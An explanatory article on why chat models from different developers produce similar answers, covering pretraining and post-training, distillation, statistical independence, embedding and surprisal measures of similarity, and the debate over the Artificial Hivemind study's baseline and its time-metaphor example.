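# Why AI models from different companies give similar answers

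## How chat models are made and what separate developers have in common

Chat models are the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A person types a request, called a prompt, and the model writes a reply. More than twenty companies and institutes build these models, yet their replies are often much alike, even when a prompt leaves room for thousands of good ones. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked many models for a two- or three-sentence description of a line of slim iPhone cases with bold designs. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from OpenAI in San Francisco, both produced the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". The prompt included "iPhone" and "bold", but not "elevate" or "eye-catching". One-word replies can also be alike. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name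 a tree, and 95% of the answers were "oak".

Both companies' models may open with "elevate" because advertising copy often uses the word, because one model learned from text the other had written, or because the same kind of paid reviewer liked that sort of sentence at both companies. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing roughly how developers build a model and at which stages two of them could use the same material.

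### Predicting text and sampling from the prediction

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying these along a whole text x gives the probability of that text:

P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Training adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, so that the model assigns higher probability to the texts in the training set. The training software does this by minimising the sum of −log P over the tokens of those texts, where P is the probability the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. The model learns grammar, facts and clichés the same way, because they all help predict the next token.

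To write a reply, the software repeatedly draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities and adds it to the text, a process called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are chosen. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, if a model gives "river" 60%, "thief" 30% and "weaver" 10% after "Time is a", those probabilities stay the same at temperature 1. They become about 78%, 20% and 2% at temperature 0.5, and 47%, 33% and 19% at temperature 2. Temperature 0 means always taking the most likely token. Another common setting, top-p, limits the draw to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

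Jiang and colleagues used temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9, which keep most of the randomness in a model's answers. But a provider may not apply the temperature a researcher requests. Parikh reran the one-word prompts at temperature 0 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, and the answers from 47 of the 105 models varied as much as before. These included every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on. So an outside researcher often cannot tell how much of a model's consistency comes from its training and how much from the way the company serves it.

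### Pretraining and the common web

Most companies keep their training methods secret. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, publishes its methods in full, including the data, so its Olmo 3 models make a good guide. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining run of about 5.5 trillion tokens for the larger model, mostly web pages, code and scientific papers. A second, much shorter stage of 100 billion tokens concentrates on mathematics, code and question answering, and a third on long documents. These three stages produce a base model, and took about 47 of the 56 days needed for the whole training process, on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors. The institute deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the second stage, so the boundary between the base model and later training is not entirely clean.

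Web text is the first source that developers share. The European Union's AI Act requires them to publish a summary of their training content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, and so does Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Both companies also ran their own crawlers over the public web well into 2026, by which time it contained a good deal of text from earlier chat models.

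The two corpora are known to share a source, but there is no public record of how much they overlap. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* criticizes most providers for naming Common Crawl without giving the version, which leaves outsiders unable to look up which pages were included. Developers also filter and weight the pages by their own rules.

### Turning a base model into an assistant

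A base model continues text. Given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", since lists of questions are common on the web (an example from Lambert's 2025 textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Post-training gets the model to reply "Paris".

The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model is still trained to predict the next token, but the texts are now instructions paired with good answers. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT used roughly ten thousand such pairs, most written by people. In 2024, the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. In a stricter version, the new model learns to match the older one's full set of next-token probabilities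 rather than just its text. Distillation is the most direct way a turn of phrase could pass from one company's model to another's, even if the companies have no contact.

Lambert judges that synthetic data "has largely won" over human writing for this stage. It is less clear what the closed developers use. OpenAI names its own GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra, which would make OpenAI's models similar to each other but doesn't explain similarities with Anthropic's or Google's. OpenAI also mentions specialised "third-party models" without naming them. Anthropic lists large language models among its sources of synthetic data but doesn't name them either.

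Next comes preference optimization. Someone looks at two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. From many such judgments the developer trains a reward model, which assigns each answer a score r, usually so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The chat model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. This alone would push the model toward any quirks the reward model overrates, so developers subtract a penalty from the score. The penalty is β times a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the fine-tuned model it started as, so a large β keeps it close to that starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but trains the chat model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

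Separate developers can share public preference data or the workers who supply human judgments. Lambert credits UltraFeedback, a preference dataset judged by a model, with starting the spread of DPO, and describes it as arguably still the best for open recipes a year later. Laboratories also buy human judgments from a limited number of annotation firms, of which Scale AI is the best known, and these firms schedule their workers weeks ahead across many clients. OpenAI confirms that vendors helped create data for GPT-6 Astra but does not name them. If the same workers serve two laboratories, their tastes may end up in both models. But each laboratory agrees its own detailed instructions with the firm, and these could lead the same workers to judge differently.

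The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, describes checking whether a mathematical answer matches the expected one, whether software passes its tests, and whether an agent finds the right fact. These checks don't depend on a judge's taste. If two models trained this way agree on a correct proof, their agreement needs no further explanation, but it would if they gave the same wrong number.

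Olmo 3's entire post-training took about nine days. Lambert estimates that post-training took about 5% of the computing for DeepSeek's R1, and he expects the share to keep growing. Post-training still matters for what a model answers, because a few thousand examples are enough to change its behaviour substantially.

Some possible causes of the similarity don't belong to any single stage of development. Developers watch public leaderboards such as Arena, where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote, and the same crowd's votes could pull two companies toward one style even if their models shared no training text. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) suggests that separately trained models might converge because they share the transformer architecture, the objective of next-token prediction and some fine-tuning procedures. There may also be no particular shared source. Jiang and colleagues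 leave the cause open but list generalization as one possibility. A model trained on enough English may arrive at "elevate" whichever pages it was trained on. This last explanation is awkward because it predicts that models will be similar but not where to find a source of the similarity.

### Three senses of "independent"

People often defend the use of several models on the ground that the models are independent. The word has three meanings here. Models are organizationally independent if separate firms trained separate weights. They are causally independent if nothing that shaped one also shaped the other. They are statistically independent if, once the right answer to a question is known, one model's answer gives no further information about the other's. For answers A and B and right answer Y,

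P(A, B | Y) = P(A | Y) · P(B | Y).

The condition on Y matters because two good models will agree most of the time just by both being right, which isn't evidence of a connection between them.

Two students who never met but studied from the same history textbook are organizationally independent but not causally independent. Whether their mistakes are statistically independent depends on the book. If each student gets 20 of 100 exam questions wrong and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss about 4 of the same questions (20% of 20%). But suppose the book misprints the dates that answer 10 of the questions. Each student gets those 10 wrong, plus another 10 of the remaining 90 through carelessness. Both now miss about 11 of the same questions, and they give the same wrong date on 10 of them.

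If two students share a book with no misprints, their mistakes are unrelated. Two students with different books can still both fall for the same trick question. So a shared source and correlated mistakes can each occur without the other.

Organizational independence is the easiest kind of independence to document for chat models. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra is not a fine-tune of a prior model, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) says the same of Gemini 3 Pro. Some models are not independent in this sense. The Allen Institute, for example, built versions of Tülu 3 on top of Meta's Llama 3.1. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 are not causally independent, because both companies list Common Crawl as a data source. Statistical independence is the kind that matters to someone who wants a second opinion, and it can't be established from disclosure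 forms. Measuring it requires putting the same questions to both models and counting how often their answers match.

A prompt such as "write a metaphor about time" has no right answer, so we can't control for one when comparing two models' replies. We can instead ask whether seeing one model's reply helps us guess the other's. The software samples each model's reply separately, so if seeing one reply does help, the reason must be that both models give higher probability to the same replies.

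### One model repeating itself, and different models agreeing

A model given the same prompt ten times may produce replies that barely differ. Jiang and colleagues call this intra-model repetition, and they use inter-model homogeneity for similarity between different models' replies to the same prompt. The two often occur together, and a single similarity figure for a large pool of answers combines them.

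A model can repeat its own answer without matching other models. In Parikh's census, Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese in all eight runs, while other models usually named cheddar. Someone who wants a different answer won't get one by asking Fable again, but probably will by asking another company's model.

If p₁, p₂, … are the probabilities that one model gives to the possible answers, two of its own replies match with probability Σpᵢ². Replies from two models with probabilities p and q match with probability Σpᵢqᵢ, which is at most √(Σpᵢ² · Σqᵢ²). Models that seldom repeat themselves therefore cannot often match each other, but they can still draw on the same set of replies. If two models each choose evenly from the same hundred metaphors, any two replies match 1% of the time, whether they come from one model or both, yet the second model can produce nothing that the first could not.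 Microsoft's WizardLM-2 is a fairly close real example. At ordinary temperature it gave Parikh about four different answers in eight runs, while at temperature 0 its answers were the most conventional of the panel.

For this reason, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compares the distance between different models' replies with the distance between replies from the same model, across 18 models and 279 open-ended prompts. Its score is 1 when the two distances are equal and 0 when different models' replies are as far apart as randomly paired replies. The two imaginary models with their hundred metaphors would score 1, even though their replies almost never match.

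## Measuring how alike two models' answers are

Two replies can be alike in their exact wording, central idea, overall meaning or form (length, layout and tone). The central idea is the main thing a reply proposes, such as time being a river, while the overall meaning also includes everything else it says. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, found it fairly easy to vary an answer's form, here including wording, while keeping its content ("I feel fine" and "I feel very well"), but almost impossible to vary the content while keeping the form. Long stretches of shared wording are therefore good evidence of a shared idea, but a lack of shared wording is only weak evidence that the ideas differ.

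Different measures of similarity can give very different results for the same pair of answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Ziliang Qiu and colleagues compare two explanations of a linear graph, a set of points connected in a row. The first is long, with headings, formal notation and a list of applications. The second is a few short paragraphs with an example that runs from A to E. The central idea is the same, but the definitions conflict. The first correctly gives each end point one connection, while the second gives every point two, which would close the row into a loop and contradicts its own example. Three people rated the pair from 1 (as different as two answers to the question could be) to 5 (nearly identical), and their averages were 3 for meaning and 1 for form. The embedding similarity was 0.852, on a scale where identical texts get 1.

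### Embedding similarity

Most studies of longer replies rely on embedding similarity. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts on related subjects get vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom divides out their lengths. For example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6. Vectors pointing the same way have a cosine of 1, and vectors at right angles have a cosine of 0.

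Researchers then average over many pairs. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) drew 50 replies to each prompt from each of 23 models. To compare two models, it paired every reply from one with every reply from the other, giving 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs for each prompt, and averaged the cosines over the pairs and then over the prompts. To measure how much one model repeats itself, it used the 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs among that model's own replies to each prompt.

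An average can hide how much similarity varies between pairs of replies. The average is 0.80 if every pair has a similarity of 0.80, but also if half the pairs are near copies at 0.95 and the other half are at 0.65. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that a pool of replies with one dominant metaphor and several rare ones can have the same average as a pool of mild rephrasings.

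Similarity scores also depend on which embedding model a researcher picks. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved that the cosine can be arbitrary for some simple linear models, because it depends on training details unrelated to the items compared. They warn that deep networks may have similar problems, but don't prove it. Another known problem is anisotropy, where an embedding model's vectors point in a narrow range of directions, so even unrelated items have a high cosine. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) describes a simple check for whether the cosine is reliable for a given embedding model.

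Davey and colleagues tested how much this matters. Switching from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small to another embedding model, BGE-M3, raised the average similarity of different people's answers from 0.657 to 0.727, though the answers were the same. For each model in each language, they also computed how much more similar the model's repeated answers were to each other than people's answers were. The two embedding models ranked these gaps almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.92 (1 means the orders are the same and 0 means they are unrelated). The gap also appeared when they counted shared four-character sequences instead of using embeddings. But they ran these checks only on repeated answers from single models. They measured similarity between different models with just one embedding model, so that comparison is less well supported.

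### Checking the measure against human judgments

The graph explanations were one of 90 pairs that eight people rated for Qiu and colleagues. The pairs came from Infinity-Chat, a collection of real users' open-ended prompts that Jiang and colleagues built for *Artificial Hivemind*. Three people rated each pair for overall similarity, and a day later they rated its similarity in meaning and in form separately. Embedding similarity had a Spearman correlation of 0.417 with the meaning ratings and 0.140 with the form ratings, and the second correlation was not significantly different from zero.

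Matching sentence by sentence captured similarity in meaning better, with a correlation of 0.606, even though it used the same embedding model. For each sentence in reply A, the method finds the most similar sentence in reply B, and the average of these best matches is P. Doing the same from B to A gives R. The score is 2PR / (P + R). If B is a long reply that contains everything in a short reply A and much more, P might be 0.9 and R only 0.6, for a score of 0.72. A single vector for each whole reply can fail to distinguish that extra material from the general topic.

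Some of the shortfall on meaning comes from disagreement between raters. When two people rated the same pairs for meaning, their ratings correlated at only 0.445, so no measure could have matched them perfectly. The study is also small, with a 95% interval of 0.220 to 0.586 for embeddings and 0.462 to 0.722 for sentence matching, so the size of sentence matching's advantage is uncertain. Both replies in a pair answered the same prompt, which made the test harder by removing the differences of topic that embedding models detect best. The test is still fair, because studies of similarity between models also compare replies to the same prompt.

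Noisy ratings can't explain the result for form, since the raters agreed much better on form (0.688). Their judgments of form correlated with visible features, such as whether both replies used lists (0.590). The researchers had edited some replies to add or remove such features, which might have weakened the link with embeddings. But across Infinity-Chat's 500 original pairs, embedding similarity was also nearly unrelated to similarity in length (0.075) and only weakly related to shared use of lists (0.139).

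If one model's style is extreme, it can still distort an embedding comparison. In a pilot for *The One-Word Census*, an embedding measure rated Baidu's Ernie 4.5 as the model with the most unusual content. Parikh read the replies and found that the difference was in wordiness and formatting. When answers were limited to one word, Ernie was more conventional than most models.

Ideas are harder to compare than topics. *StructSim* (Yang, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) used proposals for washing clothes with less water. Cleaning with pressurised carbon dioxide and cleaning with near-critical water (very hot water under pressure) both rely on a pressurised fluid, but their descriptions share few words. Two other proposals both use microbubbles, but in one the bubbles stick to dirt and float it away, and in the other ultrasound shakes them until they knock the dirt loose. Experts judge similarity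 by the mechanism, while embeddings tend to follow surface details. *StructSim* used a language model to split each idea into purpose, mechanism and implementation, then compared the parts, giving most weight to the core mechanism. Its results agreed with 12 experts' judgments 31% better than the best embedding method did.

Asking a language model whether two ideas match would be simpler, but Yang and colleagues note that its answers can change from run to run or with the order of the items. Schaeffer and colleagues add that the method is circular, because models tend to favour text that resembles their own. StructSim reduces the inconsistency by using the model only once per idea, but it still depends on a model's judgment of what counts as the core of an idea.

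### Putting different measures on one scale

A raw distance on one measure can't be compared with a raw distance on another. This is the reason for the 0-to-1 score from Qiu and colleagues mentioned earlier. Its formula is

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

D_inter is the average distance between different models' replies to the same prompt, D_intra is the average distance between one model's own replies to it, and D_random is the average distance between replies drawn at random from all prompts and models. For embeddings, where distance is 1 minus the cosine, the three averages were 0.176, 0.101 and 0.895:

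N = (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101) = 0.719 / 0.794 ≈ 0.905

They also used BLEU, a measure of how many runs of one to four words two texts share. Its distances were 0.939 between models, 0.837 within a model and 0.992 at random:

N = (0.992 − 0.939) / (0.992 − 0.837) = 0.053 / 0.155 ≈ 0.34

Replies from different models are almost as similar as replies from the same model when compared by embeddings, but much less similar when compared by wording. Even one model's replies rarely share long phrases, and different models' replies share hardly more of them than random pairs do.

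N depends partly on how much each model repeats itself, so it can change even when D_inter doesn't. If D_intra for embeddings fell from 0.101 to 0.05, for example, N would drop to 0.85. The random pairs also mostly answer different prompts, which stretches the scale. Two replies to the same prompt could have quite different ideas and an embedding distance of 0.30, and N would still be about 0.75. A value near 0.9 therefore doesn't mean the answers are 90% the same. The researchers use N only to rank their measures against each other, and they report the raw distances alongside it.

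### Exact answers and surprisal

One-word answers avoid most of these difficulties, because "oak" either matches "oak" or it doesn't. Parikh scores a model by how unexpected its answers are, given the answers of every other model. For an answer a, the score is

s(a) = −log₂ [ (count(a) + 1) / (n + V) ]

Here count(a) is how often the other models gave that answer, n is the total number of their answers, and V is the number of distinct answers from all the models, including the one being scored. The result is in bits, and each extra bit means the answer is half as likely. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers.

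Suppose other models asked to name a tree gave 96 answers: 79 oak, 11 maple, 4 pine and 2 elm. If the model being scored names one of these four trees, V is 4. "Oak" then scores −log₂(80/100), or about 0.32 bits, and "maple" scores −log₂(12/100), or about 3.06 bits. If the model answers "willow", which no other model gave, V rises to 5 and the score is −log₂(1/101), or about 6.66 bits. Without smoothing, which adds 1 to each count, the score for "willow" would be infinite, and one odd answer would outweigh all the others. Parikh tried several other amounts of smoothing, and the ranking of models stayed almost the same.

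A low score means that a model gives common answers, which isn't quite the same as being typical. In the tree example, a model that always answers "oak" scores 0.32, while a model that names the four trees in the same proportions as the other models averages about 0.90, because it sometimes gives the rarer answers. The score also depends on which other models are in the pool. A developer with many models in the pool could make their usual answers look ordinary, so Parikh rescored each model after removing related models. The new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.993.

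Asking for a single word could itself push models toward stock answers. But "oak" made up 95% of first answers without that instruction, compared with 94% with it. Names were an exception. "Picasso" was the most common one-word answer for a painter, while replies without the one-word limit most often began with Vincent van Gogh. The method also can't measure tone, structure or argument, where longer replies may differ most.

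### What to compare the similarity with

Whether a similarity of 0.75 is high depends on the baseline, which is the similarity expected without the effect being studied. Researchers have used four baselines, each to answer a different question. All the figures below are cosine similarities computed with text-embedding-3-small, but the two studies used different prompts and models, so only figures from the same study are directly comparable.

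| Baseline | Question it answers | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to different prompts | Are the models at least responding to the same prompt? | about 0.11 (Schaeffer and colleagues) |
| Different ideas in reply to one prompt | Do the replies share more than topic, language and format? | 0.70 to 0.72 (Schaeffer and colleagues) |
| The same model asked again | Does switching models add variety? | 0.857, against 0.750 between models (Davey and colleagues) |
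| Different people answering one prompt | Are models more alike than people are? | 0.657, against 0.750 between models (Davey and colleagues) |

Almost any two sensible replies to the same prompt will score as more alike than the pairs in the first baseline, which answer different prompts. One such pair is a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph on what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* includes pairs of this kind but describes them as a reference for the scale, "not a matched baseline".

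The second baseline is much stricter. It pairs replies with different core ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues found such pairs in two ways, by grouping the embeddings (median similarity 0.723) and by having Claude Fable 5 label the core idea of each reply from its text (0.703). Because all the replies came from models, any house style the models share would raise this baseline too and hide part of the similarity being measured. The baseline also doesn't measure how often models choose the same idea. If 998 of 1,000 replies were about rivers and two were about thieves, a river reply and a thief reply would still have a similarity of about 0.7.

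For someone deciding whether to open a second assistant, the natural alternative is to ask the first one again. In Davey and colleagues' data, replies from different models were less alike than one model's repeated replies, so switching added some variety. How much it adds depends on how much randomness each model uses in sampling, since a second model adds less when the first one's replies already vary widely.

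The comparison with people is the most relevant to the worry that models will narrow what people write and think, but the hardest to set up, because nobody can ask a person the same question 50 times and get fresh answers. Davey and colleagues had only about three human answers per prompt, each from a different person, and the models' replies were about four times as long. They found that replies from a single model were more alike than replies from different people. To check whether length explained this, they cut every reply to 500 characters, and the difference barely changed.

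In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) controlled for format by giving 22 models and 102 people standard creativity tests, such as listing ten words that are as unrelated as possible. Everyone's answers to a test have the same structure, so similar writing habits can't be mistaken for similar ideas. For their statistical tests, they used only one model from each of seven families, because models from the same developer might resemble each other for uninteresting reasons.

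It is also getting harder to be sure that people wrote the human answers. Wenger and Kenett removed 12 of their 114 original participants as suspected bots, and repeated the comparison with answers that other researchers had collected in person before chatbots were common. But those older answers are public, so the models may have trained on them. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human replies in a small pilot, but left out the results because they suspected that a language model had written most of the replies.

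## The Artificial Hivemind study and the dispute over its baseline

Jiang and colleagues posted *Artificial Hivemind* in October 2025, and it won one of the four best-paper awards given by NeurIPS (2025), a major machine-learning conference. In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues published a critique based partly on answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. The critics accept that models' answers are somewhat alike, but argue that much of the measured similarity arises simply because the models are answering the same prompt, and that the study misdescribes its best-known example.

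### Collecting the prompts and answers

Earlier work on variety in models' answers often used narrow tasks, such as picking a random number or name. Jiang and colleagues wanted real users' prompts, so they started with WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. They kept harmless English prompts of 15 to 200 characters sent to GPT-4 models. GPT-4o classified 26,070 of the resulting 37,426 prompts as open-ended, including "Name one meaning of life" and "Write a May the 4th joke."

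The sorting held up fairly well. The researchers had three people judge each of 100 sampled prompts, and a majority rated 89 of them open-ended. But the prompts varied a lot in how open they were. Raters thought a prompt had more than 20 reasonable answers in 35% of the judgments, and fewer than three in 19%. Unrelated models will often give the same answer to a prompt with so few reasonable answers.

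The researchers then put 100 of the prompts to more than 70 models, 50 times each, which makes over 350,000 answers. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, all of which are now well out of date. (The team also gathered 31,250 human judgments of answers, mainly to test reward models and automated judges.)

### The evidence for a hivemind

The average embedding similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 for the 25 models in the main results. The full results cover many more pairs. The table compares several models with the November 2024 version of GPT-4o.

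| Model compared with GPT-4o (November 2024) | Developer | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| The same version, asked again | OpenAI | 0.882 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | OpenAI | 0.822 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 0.814 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | 0.790 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 0.769 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.751 |

GPT-4o's answers were more similar to DeepSeek-V3's than to those of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. They were almost as similar to DeepSeek-V3's as to those of a GPT-4o version released three months earlier. So, at least for GPT-4o, knowing which companies built the other models isn't enough to predict which ones it will resemble.

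Rewording a prompt made little difference to how similar the answers were. The researchers had GPT-4.1 paraphrase 30 of the prompts four times each, and 42 models answered every version. Answers to the same wording had an average similarity of 0.821, against 0.781 for answers to different wordings of the same prompt. The similarity therefore doesn't depend on a particular phrase in the prompt that leads every model to a similar answer.

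Besides the shared phrases about iPhone cases, two models produced the same motto, character for character, for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help.

The best-known example is a plot of answers to the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time". Jiang and colleagues took 50 answers from each of 25 models and reduced the answers' embeddings to two dimensions with principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. They saw two clusters, a larger one in which time was a river and a smaller one in which it was a weaver.

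"Artificial Hivemind" also tried to measure whether different models' answers had become indistinguishable. For each prompt, it pooled the 1,250 answers from the 25 models and picked out the 50 most similar to one another. If each model's answers were distinct from the other models' answers, all 50 would come from a single model. On average, they came from about eight models, and for some prompts from more than ten.

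Co-author Yulia Tsvetkov warned that such convergence could lead to "shared blind spots and correlated errors", in an announcement by the Allen School (2026), the University of Washington's computer science school. The similarity results alone can't show this, because the prompts were chosen for having no single right answer, so two models that both compare time to a river haven't made a mistake.

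### One river instead of two clusters

Schaeffer and colleagues had 2,150 answers to the time prompt from 43 of the original models. All 43 have openly available weights, and they are a somewhat different set from the 25 models in the plot. When Schaeffer and colleagues made the same kind of plot from these answers, its two dimensions accounted for only 18% of the variation among the embeddings. Two answers that appear close together on such a plot can therefore be far apart in the dimensions it leaves out.

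They then ran clustering methods on fuller versions of the embeddings. At the main settings, the number of clusters ranged from 4 to 44 depending on the method, and some coarser settings produced exactly two. This undermines the two-cluster description, but it also means that clustering can't establish how many ideas there are.

Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 list everything that each answer compared time to, using only the text. A river appeared in 90.2% of the original answers, followed by a thief in 4.5%. Weaving appeared in only 3.3%. The researchers also collected 750 new answers from 15 models, mostly newer ones, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A river appeared in 80.5% of these answers, followed by a sculptor (18.4%), a thief (16.4%) and a weaver (13.6%).

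The percentages add up to more than 100 because some answers offered several metaphors. Of the new answers, 132 did this, and they came from only five models. Gemini 3.1 Pro listed several metaphors 86% of the time, while OpenAI's models never did.

Most of the rarer metaphors come from these lists. The new answers compared time to 37 different things, but 26 of those appeared only in lists. The original answers included 144 comparisons, and 66 of them came only from QwQ-32B-Preview, an Alibaba model that tends to brainstorm. A model that lists a river, a candle and a train gives more metaphors than one that gives only a river, but it may well still list the river first.

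Without the lists, the concentration is much stronger. The river accounts for 85.1% of the 617 new answers that gave a single metaphor and 92.0% of the 1,995 original ones. Schaeffer and colleagues summarize the variety with an effective number of metaphors,

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of metaphor i. Ten equally common metaphors would give 10, and one universal metaphor would give 1. The new single-metaphor answers give 1.86. Put another way, two of these answers picked at random would both use the river about 72% of the time (0.851²), and two of the original ones about 85% of the time (0.92²).

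The critics are right that there was no sizable second cluster, but their correction makes the answers look more alike, since two popular metaphors would have been more variety than one. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly say they aren't claiming the answers are diverse. The tail of rare answers still matters to anyone who wants a different metaphor, because it shows that models can produce others but seldom do.

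Language models did nearly all the labelling. This is a small concern here because anyone with the text can check whether an answer mentions a river, though it would be a larger one for a subtler judgment. A second reader, also a language model, read 100 answers from each set without seeing the first labels. Its labels for whether a river was present matched the first ones for all 100 of the new answers and 98 of the original ones.

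Models also agree unusually often when the topic is time. Schaeffer and colleagues asked the same 15 models for metaphors about 11 other topics, and had Claude Fable 5 assign one core idea to each of 100 answers per topic. They did this twice with different samples. These are the average shares of answers that expressed the most common idea.

| Topic of the metaphor | Share with the most common idea |
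|---|---|
| Change | 72% |
| Time | 68% |
| The Internet | 63% |
| Love | 41% |
| Hope | 24% |
| Nature | 23% |

The figure for time is lower than the river's 80.5% because this method allows only one idea per answer and may separate ideas differently. Two answers about time would both express the most common idea in about 46% of pairs (0.68²), compared with about 5% for nature. Someone who knew only the river example would greatly overestimate how often models agree on a metaphor.

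### How alike are two different ideas?

The longest-running part of the dispute concerns the similarity score of 0.8, which Jiang and colleagues treated as a sign of convergence. They compared it with scores for pairs of answers to different prompts, which suggested a gap of about 0.7. Only about one in 2,000 of those pairs is that similar. The critics use a stricter baseline, pairs of answers that give different ideas in response to the same prompt. The median score for those pairs is 0.70 to 0.72, so 0.8 is only about 0.1 higher.

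Medians don't show how often such pairs pass the threshold. The next table does, for both of the critics' ways of finding different ideas.

| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, as Jiang and colleagues reported | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, grouped by embedding | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, labelled by Claude Fable 5 | 54% | 20% |

More than half of the pairs with different ideas exceed 0.7, so a similarity of 0.75 is very weak evidence that two answers share an idea. But pairs in general pass 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The critique does not remove this excess, and Schaeffer and colleagues call it real. The first row may slightly understate the excess, because its figures come from a sampling method meant to add variety, and those under ordinary sampling were at least as high.

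A rough calculation turns the excess into a statement about ideas. Let s be the share of pairs with the same idea, and d the share of different-idea pairs above 0.8. Even if every same-idea pair passed the threshold, the total above it could be at most s + (1 − s)d. For that to reach 0.612, s must be at least

(0.612 − d) / (1 − d).

This is about 43% with d = 0.32 and about 52% with d = 0.20. So if the rows of the table are comparable, roughly half of the pairs or more shared an idea. The rows are only loosely comparable, because the answers came from different sets of models and prompts.

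A more serious limit is that the 61% includes pairs of answers from the same model, which are more alike than answers from two different models. The averages of 0.71 to 0.82 for cross-model pairs are better evidence about models from different companies. The lowest of these is no higher than the median for different ideas. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.751, are only slightly above that median, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, at 0.814, are clearly above it. These comparisons are approximate too, but they suggest that, as far as embeddings can show, the case for a cross-model effect is strong for some pairs of models and weak for others.

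Embeddings are a limited way to tell whether two answers share an idea. When one pair of answers shared an idea and another pair didn't, the pair with the shared idea had the higher cosine similarity only about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Answers that share an idea can therefore score low, and a high score can overstate how much two answers have in common.

The right threshold also depends on the prompt. Across the 50 prompts the critics tested, the typical similarity between answers from different clusters ranged from 0.26 to 0.90, and it was above 0.8 for 11 of them. A fixed threshold would pick out near copies for some prompts but count ordinary disagreement as convergence for others.

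Schaeffer and colleagues also compared answers to unrelated prompts, to check whether a model's own style might be inflating their stricter baseline. The median similarity was 0.111 for pairs of answers from the same model and 0.109 for pairs from different models, so a model's own style adds almost nothing to the similarity when the topic changes. The test can't rule out a style that all the models share, or one that appears only when they write about the same topic.

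### What eight models out of 25 means

Schaeffer and colleagues consider the study's best-designed measurement to be its count of how many different models produced the 50 most similar answers, because it compares models with each other within a single pool. But they object that nobody knows what number to expect. Jiang and colleagues gave only the lowest possible count, which is one, when a single model supplies all 50 answers.

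The critics worked out an upper end. Suppose that an answer's position in the pool had nothing to do with which model wrote it, so that picking 50 similar answers was like drawing 50 at random from the 1,250. Any one model wrote 50 of the 1,250, and the chance of missing all of them is about 0.125. The expected number of models in the draw is then

25 × (1 − 0.125) ≈ 21.9.

The observed figure of eight is between 1 and 22, somewhat closer to 1. This is a reason not to describe the models as interchangeable, since a model's answers still tend to resemble its own other answers more than other models' answers. But the result also shows that close similarity isn't limited to answers from the same model.

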